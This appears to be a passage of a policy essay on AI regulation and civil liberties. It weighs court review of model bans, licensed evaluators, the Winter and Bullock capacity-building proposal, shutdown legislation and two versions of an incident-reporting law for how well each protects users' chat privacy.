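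Courts have sometimes blocked presidential actions quickly. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills within two months of the seizure. But *Manufactured Emergencies*, in the Yale Law Journal, notes that such interventions were not regular. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic and an order for all federal agencies to stop using its products. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* reports that the judge found the government's broad punitive measures likely unlawful.

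Despite that ruling, the administration used a different law against the same company three months later. The June export directive lasted 18 days, and the government lifted it before any court had ruled on it. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If so, the draft's court procedure would not cover the only power officials have used to take an American model off the market.

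Court review of a model ban would also do little for users' privacy, because the developer would be defending its business and nobody would represent the people whose chats the government wanted to read. After 2001 the secret surveillance court heard only from government lawyers and approved the collection of nearly everyone's calling records. To protect users, a law that permitted access to chats would need to provide a lawyer to argue for them, have the court publish its opinions, and require a judge to approve access to each person's chats.

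### Independent inspectors

Outside inspectors could tell the government whether a model is dangerous without giving officials direct access to a company's records. The Anthropic draft would require evaluations every 180 days. The company could pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that this deadline does not start when the danger first appears.

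Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by requiring licenses. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of AI companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the website LessWrong.

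Giving inspectors more power can also create a privacy risk. The June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have given licensed auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Those records can include customers' conversations. An auditor might need to read some to test whether safeguards work, but the law could require the company to remove names first and forbid the auditor from taking copies away.

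### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim argued that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, since states would lose their power to act. He also called it rigid because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

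The draft has a high threshold, an independent judge and no easy way for an agency to expand its own authority. These features would reassure someone worried about ever-growing controls, and they probably bring the draft closer than any other current proposal to a built-in limit on how far oversight can grow. Safety advocates who expect the danger to grow objected to the same features, largely because that limit made the draft seem too weak.

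A rigid law also has a drawback for civil libertarians. If its procedure is too slow for a real emergency, officials will look for another power, and the alternatives have fewer safeguards.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose preparing for AI dangers without choosing the rules in advance. They argue that nobody knows what very advanced AI will be able to do, that governments usually regulate new technologies badly when they guess, and that a competent agency takes years to build. They would therefore avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on building the government's ability to regulate later.

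Their program includes reports from developers, whistleblower protections, model testing, better security at AI companies and higher pay for government experts. They describe the burden as small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months, mostly about safety tests and security. The rule would not have required information about users.

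Some of the later rules could be if-then commitments, which take effect only if a specified event occurs. Winter and Bullock would also let an agency update the definition of a frontier model. They note that SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have become outdated within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system.

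Their essay states directly that early oversight softens the response to a crisis. The better informed a government is, they write, "the less heavy-handed its response in such emergency situations will have to be". This is plausible, because officials who could test Fable 5 themselves might have seen in June that weaker models could perform the same hacking task. But "will have to be" describes what a sensible government would need to do, and a frightened or hostile one may do more.

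Winter and Bullock discuss the objection that having capacity ready encourages regulators to use it, which they compare to giving a hammer to regulators who then "hallucinate nails". They answer that most of their measures are hard to abuse and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. They left out broader emergency powers because they worry that a government could use control over advanced AI to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies. In a shorter article that July, Bullock (2026) conceded that he could not promise that nobody would abuse the new authorities.

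Relying on the White House is the weakest part of this answer, because the president's own administration issued the June directive. The distinction between testing models and collecting information about people is more convincing. In 2001 and 2020, governments expanded surveillance with tools that already collected such information. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities gives officials much less to misuse. The objection would become much stronger if the government also built systems to receive and search user data, even if it promised not to use them.

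The flexible definitions need a similar limit. An agency should be able to update the computing threshold that defines a frontier model, because it goes out of date. But the statute should fix which information the agency can collect, so that extending collection to users would require a public vote.

### Laws that work under a hostile executive

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* starts from the weakness in that answer. It borrows the engineering idea of graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working when a part fails, as an airplane can land after losing an engine. The essay argues that lawmakers should write AI laws on the assumption that the president may someday be hostile to their purpose. President Biden's AI order, for example, lasted only until the first week of the next administration.

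Its main example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. A worker punished for reporting a danger would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court. A hostile department could delay the case or rush out a bad decision, but it could not hold up the complaint indefinitely.

The essay also proposes placing technical experts outside the president's control. Congress had such a body, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until it ended the office's funding in 1995. A more ambitious plan would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) give technical help to state attorneys general. That plan now looks less secure because, as a reader noted in a comment under Bullock's article, the Supreme Court ruled on June 29 that the president can fire FTC commissioners at will.

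A right to sue, like the one in the whistleblower bill, could also protect users. If an agency collected their chats unlawfully, they could challenge it in court without waiting for the government to investigate itself. They would first have to find out, so the law would also need to require the company or the agency to notify them, perhaps after a delay. The Asterisk essay notes, though, that spreading power among more institutions can slow down good policies as well as bad ones.

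### A shutdown law written before the crisis

In an opinion piece in The Progressive, a student calls for passing legal authority now to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins. The student also wants "prepared legislation on the shelf", which Congress would pass only when a crisis made it politically possible.

A draft shutdown law cannot be abused before it passes, and research on policy windows suggests that legislators in a hurry adopt proposals that are already written. Civil libertarians therefore have a reason to help write one, even if they oppose a shutdown power today. Their version could allow a short suspension of a named model, require a judge's approval within days and exclude any search of users' records. It could also require a larger legislative majority for each extension, as Ackerman proposes.

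The piece calls for a framework that would work whatever the trigger, including "something we haven't imagined yet". A draft that broad would have no real trigger. Legislators could add surveillance to a narrow draft at the last minute, but they would have to write those sections themselves or find them elsewhere.

### Limits on data, and one law written two ways

Governments can repeal a sunset clause, interpret a legal trigger broadly or bypass a court, but they cannot search records that nobody kept, as Germany's official contact-tracing app showed. Limiting data collection is therefore the most dependable of these safeguards, provided the limit takes effect before the disaster.

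Incident reporting shows how much can depend on a few clauses. Both of these invented laws require AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a news story might describe them in the same words:

| Clause | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents of a report | "All relevant information, including the accounts involved" | "The date, the model, what it did, which safeguard failed and how the developer responded" |
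| Users | No rule | "No report may identify a user or quote a user's conversation" |
| Record-keeping | "Developers shall keep records of all suspected incidents for five years" | "Nothing in this Act requires a developer to keep or search conversations" |
| Sharing | "With any agency, for any lawful purpose" | "Only to prevent or investigate safety incidents" |
| Access to user records | On the agency's request | With a warrant for a particular person |
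| Expiry | None | After five years, when the agency must delete its reports unless the legislature renews the law |

Suppose five developers each have 100 million users, and their software flags one user in 10,000 each year as a possible danger. Under version A, each developer would keep 10,000 new files a year. After five years, they would hold 250,000 files in total, if nobody was flagged twice. If only 100 real incidents occurred in that time, there would be 2,500 files for each one, mostly about people who had done nothing wrong.

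After an attack, a government with version A could ask for all the files the same day, without changing the law. A government with version B would have to publicly persuade the legislature to remove several protections. Even then, it could obtain old conversations only if companies had kept them for their own reasons. But developers already store many chats, and a reporting law cannot protect those unless it also limits how long companies may keep them.

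Version B would make some investigations harder. An attacker might ask three companies' chatbots for different parts of a plan. Version A could let an agency connect the accounts, but under version B investigators would need enough evidence about one person to get a warrant, and they might miss the connection. If people died, supporters of surveillance would blame the law, as General Hayden blamed the limits his agency worked under before September 11.

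The choice matters more when the definition of an incident is wider. Three of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers for an incident report do not require that anyone was harmed. Reports of near misses could serve the purpose of early oversight by helping to prevent disasters, but under version A each report could also add names to a government file.

SB 53 is closer to version B, but a company could still name a user when it describes an incident. California could mostly fix this by adding version B's ban on identifying users.
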